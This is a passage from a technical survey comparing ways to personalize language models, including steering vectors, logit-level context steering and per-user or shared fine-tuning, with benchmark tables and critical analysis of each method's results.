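Here *x_i* is the input, *y_i* is the user's text, *ŷ_i* is the neutral text, and *h* is the hidden state at the last token. Both texts respond to the same input, so subtracting should cancel the topic and leave the style. In the earlier example, where CHAMELEON's formula mostly found what the two groups of texts shared, this formula gives (0, 4), in which only the number that differs between the groups is nonzero.

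The researchers tested StyleVector with Llama-2-7B-chat on three LaMP tasks and three from LongLaMP, a similar benchmark for longer texts. One baseline put two retrieved records in the prompt, and another used a LoRA adapter for each user. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L.

| Task | Plain model | Contriever | Per-user LoRA | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
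| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |

StyleVector's unrounded scores were the highest on every task, but it beat the plain model by more than 5 percent only on titles and tweets. Adapters trained with DPO, using the neutral texts as the rejected answers, did worse than the ordinary adapters on all six tasks.

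One user often wrote headlines like "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process". For an article about teenagers' online safety, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The user's real headline also had a colon followed by "Tips". Contriever's top match was an old headline about internet predators, which was close in topic but ranked only eighth in similarity to the style vector.

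The vector may also capture traits that most human writers share, because the subtraction keeps any difference between people's text and GPT-3.5's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate users' texts from GPT-3.5's neutral ones at every layer, but it may partly have learned to recognize human writing. Steering Ana's model with Ben's vector would show how much of the gain is personal, but they don't report such a test. When they rewrote one user's old headlines in an exclamatory style and recomputed the vector, the model's new headline ended with an exclamation mark, so the vector does carry some specific habits.

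### SteerX keeps the tokens that history influences

Much of what a person writes would look the same from anyone. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove that part before computing the vector. They score each token in a record by how much the user's other records help a model predict it:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(\text{token } t \mid \text{other records}) - \log p(\text{token } t \mid \text{no records})$$

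Suppose one of Ana's reviews begins with "Honestly", and a model gives that word a probability of 0.02 with her other reviews in context and 0.005 without them. Δ is the log of the ratio, log 4, or about 1.39. The word "the" might have a Δ close to zero. SteerX keeps tokens whose Δ is above a threshold. For reviews the threshold was 1.0, so each kept token was at least 2.7 times as likely with the user's other reviews in context.

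The surviving tokens are fragments, so Qwen3-14B turns them into a fluent description of the user's style. SteerX then mixes two contrasts:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\gamma\,\big(h(y_i) - h(\hat{y}_i)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\big(h(s_i) - h(\hat{y}_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first is the one StyleVector uses, and the second uses the description *s_i* in place of the user's text. The weight γ was 0.4 for reviews and 0.1 for Reddit posts, so most of the vector came from the description.

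Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 100 most active users in each of two datasets, Amazon film reviews and Reddit posts. Every personalized method had the same two retrieved records in its prompt, so the experiment measures what steering adds to retrieval. The CHAMELEON papers didn't test this. The scores use METEOR, a word-overlap measure that also counts matching stems and synonyms.

| Model and task | No history | Retrieval | Retrieval and StyleVector | Retrieval and SteerX |
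|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reviews | 0.191 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-8B, posts | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-14B, reviews | 0.188 | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-14B, posts | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.215 |

Retrieval produced nearly all of the gain. StyleVector added almost nothing for reviews and slightly lowered the scores for posts, and SteerX improved on StyleVector by at most 0.005.

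One reason may be that a token can depend on the user's history without reflecting a preference. If Ana mostly posts about cats, her other posts make the word "cat" more likely, so SteerX may keep her subject along with her style. The second contrast also includes the difference between a review and a description of a review, which are different kinds of text.

### GLASS combines a stable vector with a local one

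People don't write the same way everywhere, and one average vector can blur a formal style with a casual one. GLASS, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, adds two vectors at different layers:

$$h'_{G} = h_{G} + \alpha v_{G}, \qquad h'_{C} = h_{C} + \beta v_{C}$$

The global vector *v_G* stays the same for each user. GLASS computes it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and can turn the list back into a hidden state. The hope is that style and topic end up in different features. GLASS averages the features over all the tokens the user wrote and converts the average back:

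$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad v_G = W_d\,\bar{z} + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *z̄* is the average of *z*, and the *W* and *b* terms are weights from the autoencoder's earlier training.

The local vector *v_C* depends on the query. GLASS groups the user's past inputs into clusters of similar wording and computes one vector per cluster. In the positive examples, the model processes the user's real text after other helpful records from the same cluster. In the negative examples, it generates its own text after processing other users' records. The cluster's vector is the average difference between the positive and negative examples. For a new query, GLASS uses the vector of the nearest cluster.

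Chen and colleagues tested GLASS with Llama-3-8B on 200 users who had up to five records each. OPPU, an established method, trains an adapter for each user. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| Method | News headlines | Paper titles | LongLaMP-3 | LongLaMP-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.131 | 0.388 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Retrieval | 0.113 | 0.194 | 0.066 | 0.079 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.143 | 0.408 | 0.102 | 0.077 |
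| OPPU | 0.151 | 0.390 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| StyleVector | 0.152 | 0.394 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| GLASS | 0.164 | 0.430 | 0.129 | 0.095 |

GLASS scored highest on all four tasks, though its lead over OPPU on the last was negligible. The comparison with retrieval is not credible. Retrieved records halved the plain model's score on titles, whereas Salemi and colleagues found that history slightly improved titles, so something was probably wrong with this prompt.

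The table also shows that StyleVector's 26 percent gain on paper titles with Llama-2 shrank to 1.5 percent with Llama-3, whose unsteered score was more than three times Llama-2's. The vector may have helped Llama-2 mostly by making its output look like a title.

Removing the global vector from GLASS lowered the headline score to 0.138, while removing the local one lowered it only to 0.155. But the global vector may also contain what all headlines have in common, because GLASS subtracts nothing from it. The autoencoder seems to help, since using a plain average of the user's hidden states as the vector scored 0.136. GPT-5, as a judge, rated GLASS between 1.99 and 2.16 out of 5 for personalization, which was low but still the best result on every task.

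### UPSHIFT learns from requests for changes

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use a different kind of history. When Ana tells a chatbot "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", the change between the first answer and the revised one is evidence of what she wants. UPSHIFT averages this change over her conversations:

$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,\text{later}} - h_{s,\text{first}}\big)$$

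*S* is the number of conversations. The later answer can be either the answer to the user's first follow-up or the last answer in the conversation. The hidden state *h* can be taken at the answer's first token or averaged over all its tokens. Suppose three conversations give changes of (2, 5), (2, −4) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), because the topic-specific changes in the second coordinate cancel and the recurring change in the first remains.

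The first experiment used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user reveals a preference and, after a long unrelated conversation, the model answers a question to which the preference applies. With Qwen3-8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the preference from 68.8 to 76.4 percent, and accuracy at identifying the preference from 78.4 to 83.6 percent. Because the preference was already in the conversation, this shows that a vector can strengthen a preference, but not that UPSHIFT can infer one from feedback.

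The second experiment tested inference. Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, and each user held 60 four-round conversations with the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then read each profile and compared steered with unsteered answers on ten new topics. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1364 | 1342 |
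| Best version of UPSHIFT | 1605 | 1592 |
| Lead of a user's own vector over other users' vectors | 32 to 72 | 37 to 105 |
| Largest lead of the vector over its reverse | 240 | 282 |

A 240-point lead means winning about 80 percent of direct comparisons. The best version averaged over all tokens in the last answer of each conversation.

The most informative control was steering the model with other users' vectors. A user's own vector always did better, so some of the effect is personal. But even the largest lead over other users' vectors was less than half the gain over the unsteered model. If the ratings from the two tests are comparable, most of the gain came from changes that many users would like, such as more concrete detail. This estimate is rough because the control covered only five users, each compared with five others.

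Reversing the vector shows that its direction matters, but not that it is specific to the user. A vector that improved answers for everyone would also make them worse when reversed. The user profiles are another weakness because they contain careers but no preferences about answers. The simulated user and the judge both had to guess what such a person would want, and they may share the same stereotypes.

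### Is writing style evidence of wanted answers?

Wang and colleagues also distinguish imitating users from satisfying them. They argue that how people write is poor evidence of how they want to be answered.

The argument applies to StyleVector, SteerX and GLASS when they steer an assistant that answers the user, because all three take their vectors from the user's own writing. It doesn't apply when the model writes on the user's behalf, as with a tweet or a headline, which is how researchers tested them. PROSE also learns from the user's own texts, but it drafts text on that user's behalf, so the argument doesn't apply to it either. CHAMELEON takes its vectors from answers based on the model's guess about the user, so the argument applies only to the extent that the guess rests on writing style.

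CIPHER and HyperTrace avoid the problem because they use edits and choices, which are reactions to an answer. But reactions are scarcer than writing, because many people accept a mediocre answer or rephrase the question, and a follow-up may just move on to the next part of a task. Writing can also reveal what kind of answer someone needs. A question full of correct technical terms suggests that the person can follow a technical reply, even if it reveals little about the length or tone they would like.

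### A shared direction plus a personal one

If much of a personal vector is generic, a system could estimate the two parts separately. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, did this for toxic language, which some people mind more than others:

$$v_u = v_{\text{all}} + \gamma\, g_u\, \delta_u$$

The shared direction *v_all* comes from everyone's preference pairs, and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. The factor *g_u* falls to zero when the system has little information about the user, which leaves only the shared direction.

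One experiment compared steering with six other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using real users' ratings from PRISM. It measured the difference in toxicity between each answer and the one the user had liked best. Steering reduced this difference by 34.6 percent. A prompt with safety instructions and examples had the best result, reducing it by 47.4 percent.

Diaconescu and colleagues then subtracted the improvement common to all users and checked whether the remaining improvement was concentrated in the kinds of toxicity each user disliked most. By this measure, the prompt was among the least personal methods and steering among the more personal. The prompt had mostly made the model milder for everyone. The experiment measures agreement with an automatic classifier's estimate of each user's sensitivities, not with what users said offended them.

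### Comparing outputs with and without a preference

Another group of methods leaves the hidden states alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice, once with a text about the user and once without it, and amplify the difference:

$$\log p'(a) = (1+\lambda)\log p(a \mid \text{with}) - \lambda \log p(a \mid \text{without}) + \text{constant}$$

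A λ of 0 gives the ordinary prompted answer, and −1 removes the text's influence. Suppose a toddler asks about Newton's second law and the next word is either "push" or "force". The model gives "push" a probability of 0.6 when the prompt includes text describing the reader as a toddler and 0.2 when it doesn't. With λ at 1, "push" gets a weight of 0.6²/0.2 = 1.8 and "force" gets 0.4²/0.8 = 0.2, so the probability of "push" rises to 0.9.

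Too much amplification can distort the content. At a high λ, with a prompt stating that the user likes comedies, Llama-2 described *Blade Runner 2049* by stressing its supposed wordplay and absurd situations.

Three related methods build on the same comparison:

- *Linear Alignment*, by Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), makes a single update to the output probabilities in the direction of the preference.
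- Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, repeat the update many times for each token, with a penalty for moving too far from the prompted model. A formula gives the result of each step directly, which keeps the repetition cheap.
- Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, handle several preferences at once. MATO measures how well the text so far fits each one and gives more weight to any that lag behind.

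For preference *k*, MATO's weight is

$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{start}}\, e^{-R_k/\tau}$$

where *R_k* is the total log-probability gain that the preference has given the tokens written so far, and τ controls how fast the weights change. If "be expert" has a total of 2, "be accessible" has 1, both started at 0.5 and τ is 1, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on 945 queries, each with four stated preferences. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met those preferences.

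| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 3.66 | 3.36 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Linear Alignment | 4.19 | 3.87 |
| Context Steering | 4.00 | 3.52 |
| Amulet | 3.79 | 2.92 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 4.08 |

Stating the preferences in the prompt produced most of the benefit. MATO added 0.11 points with each model, and Llama did worse with Amulet than with no preferences. The test put the three older methods at a disadvantage because each was designed for a single preference, and they treat all four as one text.

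### Why these methods need a stated preference

All four methods amplify the effect of a text that describes what the user wants. Without that text, the two runs of the model are identical and there is nothing to amplify. Amulet's users type their preferences, and Luo and colleagues explicitly leave inferring them to others. A system that has only a user's history must first produce the text, for example as a self-generated insight.

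The text doesn't have to be a preference in the strict sense. In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues also ran Context Steering on raw records and on SteerX's description of them, again scoring the results with METEOR.

| Model and task | Retrieval | Context Steering on records | Context Steering on SteerX's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reviews | 0.209 | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B, posts | 0.191 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
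| Qwen3-14B, reviews | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-14B, posts | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.233 |

The description did at least as well as the raw records each time, and it beat the hidden-state version of SteerX in all four rows. A written insight worked better here when the system amplified the insight's effect on the output than when it turned the insight into a vector.

*Weightless Fine-Tuning*, the method that its developers compared with CHAMELEON, changes output scores without any description. For each token in the user's past texts, it computes an error *r*, the difference between what the user wrote and what the model predicted. If Ana began a tweet with "ugh" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.01, the error for "ugh" is 0.99. The method then estimates how correcting these errors would change the scores for the next token in a new text:

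$$\Delta z = \eta \sum_s M_s\, r_s$$

The matrix *M_s* determines how much a correction at one place in the old text should affect the new text. The method estimates it by running the model several times with random parts switched off and recording which scores rise and fall together. Zhang, Ni and colleagues report that replacing *M* with a matrix that copies each error unchanged lowered the average ROUGE-1 with Qwen3-8B from 0.335 to 0.277. The method learns from the user's own writing, so the argument about style and the answers a user wants applies to it too.

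### Access and strength

StyleVector, SteerX's vector version, GLASS and UPSHIFT need to read and change hidden states, so they can't be used with models that developers can reach only through a text interface. A vector also works only with the model that produced it, so an update to the model may require new vectors for every user. Context Steering needs less access and, as He and colleagues point out, can work through an interface that returns log probabilities. However, many commercial interfaces return them for only a few tokens or not at all.

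Every method that adds a vector also needs a suitable strength for it. On PrefEval, UPSHIFT's generation accuracy was 71.7 percent at a strength (α) of 0.02, 76.4 at 0.05 and 76.1 at 0.07. For Reddit posts, Zhao and colleagues set the strength of SteerX's output-based version to 0.75 with Qwen3-8B but 0.3 with Qwen3-14B. GLASS has two strengths to tune for answering and a third for building the local vectors, as well as a choice of layers.

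Steering vectors can take a lot of tuning. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 style traits and searched for the best layer and strength for each one on two models. They tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best value, and accepted only settings that kept the text coherent.

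Even after tuning, steering toward some traits had little effect or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone worked well on both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective worked badly. Traits that affect the whole text seem easier to steer than those that matter only in certain places, such as the end of a line. Combining several vectors weakened each trait and made the text less coherent with all four methods the researchers used. This is a problem for personalization because most people have more than one preference.

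Tuning also requires a way to tell good output from bad. StyleVector and GLASS choose their settings for each task using validation examples, with the user's real text as the correct answer. A user with only a few records has none to spare for validation, so the developer must use a steering strength that worked for other people.

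## What does tuning-based alignment do that prompting does not?

Researchers fine-tune models for personalization in two ways. Some train a single shared model to be good at inferring what any user wants. Its weights are the same for everyone, so its information about a particular user still has to come from the prompt. Others train separate weights for each user, which store part of that user's history so that it doesn't have to appear in the prompt.

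### ALOE's invented users

ALOE trains a shared model. In *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o generated both the users and their conversations.

1. The researchers wrote 20 user profiles by hand. GPT-4o wrote more in batches of 20, and the researchers dropped any that were too similar to an existing one. This gave 330 profiles, each with about eight to ten everyday facts, such as a job or a hobby.
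2. They built a pool of 71 personalities in the same way and paired the two pools at random to make 3,310 personas.
3. GPT-4o plays a persona and starts a chat, revealing a little about itself in each message.
4. After each message, another copy of GPT-4o lists what the persona has revealed so far.
5. One copy answers the message with this list in its prompt, and another answers it without the list. The two answers form a preference pair, with the answer based on the list marked as better.
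6. One of the two answers, picked at random, continues the conversation, for up to ten rounds.

Suppose the persona is a nurse with a dry sense of humor who writes "Just off a night shift and my son has a match at nine". The preferred answer might be "Brutal timing. Coffee in the stands, or a nap at half-time?" The rejected one might be "That sounds like a busy day! Remember to get some rest."

Wu and colleagues first trained models on the preferred answers, mixed with examples of models solving tasks over several turns. They then applied DPO to the pairs.

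No one ranked these answers by hand. ALOE treats an answer as better because its prompt contained the persona, much as CHAMELEON's personalized answers come from a prompt with a personal insight. ALOE therefore needs no more human labeling than the training-free methods do, but unlike them it changes the model's weights. It trains a smaller model to answer, without notes about the user, roughly as GPT-4o does with those notes in its prompt.

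### How much of ALOE's gain is personal?

The test used 100 new personas, which human annotators checked to make sure they differed from those used in training. GPT-4o played each persona for ten turns and scored every answer from 1 to 5. The score reflected how well the style suited the personality and the content suited the profile, and whether the answer was human-like, engaging and concise. The table gives the average over all ten turns.

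| Model | Before training | Supervised training on rejected answers | Supervised training on preferred answers | Preferred answers, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.57 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.42 | 3.80 | 4.16 | 4.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.85 | 4.21 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.89 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 4.65 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 32 percent across four models. OLMo's gain of 61 percent raises the average, because the other three gained only 20 to 25 percent.

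Part of the gain does not come from personalization. Training Qwen2-7B on the rejected answers, which GPT-4o also wrote but without the persona, raised its average score from 3.81 to 4.16. That is more than a third of the full gain, and for Llama-3-8B the share was half. The likely reason is that the model learns GPT-4o's chat style from these answers, and the judge, also GPT-4o, gives credit for being engaging and concise whoever the user is.

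The scores for single turns point the same way.

| Model | Turn 1, before → after training | Turn 10, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 2.87 → 4.05 | 4.70 → 4.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.38 → 4.06 | 3.46 → 4.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 → 3.85 | 3.68 → 4.60 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.55 → 4.23 | 2.82 → 4.88 |

ALOE training raised Qwen2-7B's score by 1.18 points at the first turn, when the model had seen only one message and couldn't know much about the user. That was more than its average gain of 0.95. The gain peaked at 1.78 points at turn three, and by turn ten the untrained model had almost caught up just by reading the conversation. Mistral-7B's results are the best evidence that ALOE teaches a model to learn about its user, because the gain from training grew from 0.45 to 0.92 points during the conversation.

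### ALOE as a benchmark

Other researchers now test methods on ALOE's personas, and newer models leave little room for improvement. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the score of an ordinary Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-5.6, rose from 2.93 at the first turn to 4.70 at the tenth. The paper's method, ROSA, updates a small part of the model's weights after each answer and resets them for the next persona. With ROSA, the model scored 4.99 at turn ten and averaged 4.40 over all turns, compared with 3.78 without it.

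ROSA had an unusual advantage because its model trained on the same scores that the experiment reports. Each update used the judge's score for the previous answer, and real users rarely grade every reply from 1 to 5.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on ALOE using one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Its scores are percentages and aren't comparable with the 1-to-5 scores.

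| Model and method | ALOE score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no personalization | 22.0 |
| With five retrieved records | 32.2 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 36.2 |
| With a prompt to criticize its own answer | 47.0 |
| With DPO | 64.3 |
| With MemoryBank, a long-term memory | 72.3 |
| With RLPA, which maintains a changing user profile | 75.8 |
| With CORE, the researchers' own method | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no personalization | 77.3 |

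DPO nearly tripled the small model's score, but a larger model with no special training beat every method except CORE, which is also a tuning method. CORE trains the model to decide whether each new message should change its record of the user's preferences.

The ALOE benchmark has other limits. *LikeBench* (2025) criticizes it for covering only one session per user, describing people by coarse keywords such as "extroverted", and combining everything into one score. Some researchers also train on ALOE. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) randomly splits the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing, so a model can score higher by learning how GPT-4o's invented users talk.

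### One adapter for each user

Giving Ana her own weights usually means giving her a LoRA adapter. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* of the base model frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the two together hold 65,536. Ana's adapter consists of one such pair for each matrix the developer chooses to adapt.

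*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* calls this approach One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User, or OPPU. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each task using other people's data, then froze it and trained a separate adapter on each test user's records. In the tweet-paraphrasing task, users' old tweets come without paraphrases, so the adapter just learned to predict the next word in those tweets.

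| Task and measure | No user history | Adapter | Adapter and one retrieved record | Adapter, user profile and one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.600 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.525 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 0.577 |

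The adapter helped on every task, but combining it with text in the prompt worked best. On tweets, one retrieved record with no adapter scored 0.568, well above the adapter alone.

In a further experiment, adapters trained only on the descriptions of a user's films reached an accuracy of 0.486, and adapters trained only on the tags reached 0.499. Neither is much better than 0.478, the score with no history. The adapter therefore has to learn which films Ana gives each tag to, not just which tags she uses most.

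Tuning can also help when none of the user's past records resembles the new query. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the 100 records least similar to each query. On citations, adding a retrieved record to the prompt lowered accuracy to 0.626, while the adapter still scored 0.683. But on tweets, even a dissimilar record in the prompt (0.543) did better than the adapter (0.528).

### Profile-to-PEFT generates the adapter

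*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids training an adapter for each user. Its method, Profile-to-PEFT, uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

1. The base model writes a summary of the user's history, and a retriever adds the two records most relevant to the query.
2. A frozen embedding model turns this text into a vector.
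3. The system adds a learned code for each place in the base model where the adapter will go.
4. The hypernetwork outputs the matrices *A* and *B* for each place, all in one pass.

The hypernetwork is trained on many users. It generates an adapter from a user's earlier records, and the loss is high if the adapted model assigns low probability to what the user did later. Once trained, it produces an adapter in 0.57 seconds, while training one takes about 20 seconds.

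The summary in step 1 is a self-generated insight, and it matters more than the retrieved records. In a test on users unlike those in training, classification accuracy was 0.562 with only the summary, 0.538 with only the records, and 0.581 with both. Profile-to-PEFT is therefore another way to apply a written insight, by turning it into weights.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B. The table averages accuracy over three classification tasks and ROUGE-1 over six writing tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP.

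| Method | Classification, accuracy | Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | Writing, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.505 | 0.452 | 0.287 |
| User profile in the prompt | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.312 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.344 | 0.310 |
| One adapter shared by all users | 0.522 | 0.398 | 0.295 |
| OPPU | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.301 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.580 | 0.383 | 0.322 |

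Profile-to-PEFT had the best averages for classification and writing, but it beat putting the full history in the prompt by only a small margin. It did worse than both prompts in the table on product ratings. OPPU was clearly best there, perhaps because a short summary can't convey exactly how strict a reviewer is.

### How much of a personal adapter is personal?

Fine-tuning a model on Ana's film tags teaches it about Ana, but also how to tag films. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) therefore uses a single adapter trained on all users as the baseline for personal methods. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, OPPU beat the shared adapter by 0.046 in classification accuracy but by only 0.006 on writing tasks.

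Tan and colleagues also gave the hypernetwork a random user's profile instead of the right one, again testing on users unlike those in training.

| Profile given to the hypernetwork | Classification, accuracy | Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | Writing, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.532 | 0.465 | 0.294 |
| A random user's profile | 0.570 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| The user's own profile | 0.581 | 0.258 | 0.326 |

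The wrong profile preserved 78 percent of the gain in classification, 91 percent in ratings, and only 31 percent in writing. Most of the gain in writing therefore depended on the user.

Adapters trained separately on different people also have a lot in common. *Democratizing Large Language Models* reports cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.7 between users' adapters, where 1 means that two adapters point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found 32 directions that were common in one group's adapters, then measured how much of the energy in other people's updates lay along them. An update's energy is the sum of its squared components, so an update of (4, 3) has an energy of 25, and the first direction accounts for 16 of that, or 64 percent. The 32 directions made up 0.8 percent of the dimensions but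 captured 54 to 68 percent of the energy.

Sui and colleagues used this overlap to design LINEUP. It trains a bank of small adapter pieces on many users, selects pieces to suit a new user's history, and weights them to suit each query. It then trains only eight numbers for that user, compared with 4.19 million in their version of OPPU. The selection of pieces also carries information about the user, so the eight numbers don't hold all of it. LINEUP beat eight baselines, including OPPU and Profile-to-PEFT, on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks.

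Which changes to the model helped still depended partly on the user. For each query, Sui and colleagues ranked eight shared directions by how much strengthening each one would help. For sorting news articles, the rank correlation between two queries averaged 0.40 if they came from the same user and 0.06 if they came from different users. For movie tagging, the figures were 0.15 and 0.01. Most of the variation was between queries from the same user, which is a problem for OPPU because it applies the same adapter to everything a person asks.

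### Training on follow-up messages

OPPU learns from what people write or tag. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on how people respond to a model's answers, without asking for ratings. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), has the model reread its answer in light of the user's next message. For each token of the answer, it computes

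$$A_t = \log p(\text{token } t \mid \text{conversation, next message}) - \log p(\text{token } t \mid \text{conversation})$$

Training makes tokens with a positive *A* more likely and tokens with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model drafts an email that begins with "Hey", and Ana replies "Make it more formal". If the probability of "Hey" falls from 0.4 to 0.04 when the model is also given her reply, *A* is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training then makes "Hey" less likely in her future emails. If she instead moves on to an unrelated question, the probabilities barely change, so the weights barely change either.

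SDPO can train either a shared model or a personal one. For the shared model, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. This training raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised it only to 50.7 percent. These gains come from feedback pooled over many people, so they don't show personalization.

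The personal model learned from a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 percent after 200. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers. Real people react to answers less reliably, so they would probably need many more than 50 interactions to teach a model as much.

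### Training on a user's own choices

P-RLHF, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), learns from preference pairs that each user has labeled. It gives each user a set of learned vectors, which the model processes before the prompt as if they were extra words:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

Here *e_0* is shared by all users and *o_u* is the user's own offset. The researchers train these vectors together with the language model, using a DPO loss that counts each pair twice, once with *e_u* and once with only *e_0*. A new user gets *e_0* until there are labels to learn from.

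Li and colleagues tested this on PRISM's real conversations. GPT-4o judged the answers using participants' descriptions of themselves and their feedback on other answers. P-RLHF won 62 to 66 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, even though both models received the descriptions. This suggests that people's choices contain information that their descriptions leave out. The test covered only 76 turns from 20 people, and ties counted as wins for both sides, which inflates the win rates. In another test with 256 turns from 70 people, a version that learned only from the choices won 65 percent.

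Another experiment shows how training can go too far. Li and colleagues relabeled pairs of summaries so that three of ten annotators always preferred the shorter one. The trained model then produced empty summaries for those three, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct because an empty summary is preferred to any other under their labeling rule, but a person who keeps choosing the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

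### Does tuning beat a prompt that states the preference?

The main argument for tuning is that it can change behavior that a prompt can't. For example, a model may keep writing long introductions even when told to be brief. "Be concise" could also mean two sentences or ten, while a user's choices show the length they prefer.

The most direct test compares a tuned model with a frozen one whose prompt states the user's true preference, which is the best information a written insight could give it. Li and colleagues ran this comparison with Tulu-7B and six simulated users. The model tuned with P-RLHF never saw the stated preferences, but it won 70 percent of the time on average. It won 90 percent of the time for the user who wanted concise answers but only 48 percent for the user who wanted the opposite. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that SDPO matched and sometimes beat a prompt containing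 the simulated user's full profile.

Both results support the argument, but both experimental setups favored the tuned model. GPT-4 labeled Li and colleagues' training pairs and judged the final answers, so P-RLHF could learn GPT-4's particular standard of conciseness. Qwen3-8B filled both roles in the SDPO experiment. Real users would give less feedback, and it would be less consistent.

The models were also small, and stronger ones follow instructions better. In the PROSE experiments, frozen models came close to the top score when given the user's true preferences but did much worse with an inferred description. Tuning could therefore improve little in how these models follow known preferences. Finding out what the user wants is harder for them, and changing the weights doesn't solve that problem unless the training data shows what the user wants.

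Tuning may have a more lasting advantage in imitating someone's writing, because much of a personal voice is hard to describe. In the independent test of CHAMELEON, per-user adapters did better on average than prompting with a few excerpts. CHAMELEON did too, so a model doesn't necessarily need new weights to capture what the excerpts miss.

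## What does each approach cost, and how much history does it need?

A system sets up each user once, stores the result, and then does extra work on every query. When the user's behavior changes, the system has to repeat some of the setup. Some methods also need access to the model's internals, which a developer may not have.

| Family | Setting up a user | Storage per user | Extra work per query | After new behavior | Access needed |
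|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | Index the records | The records and their index | Find records and process them as extra text | Add the new record | Text in and out |
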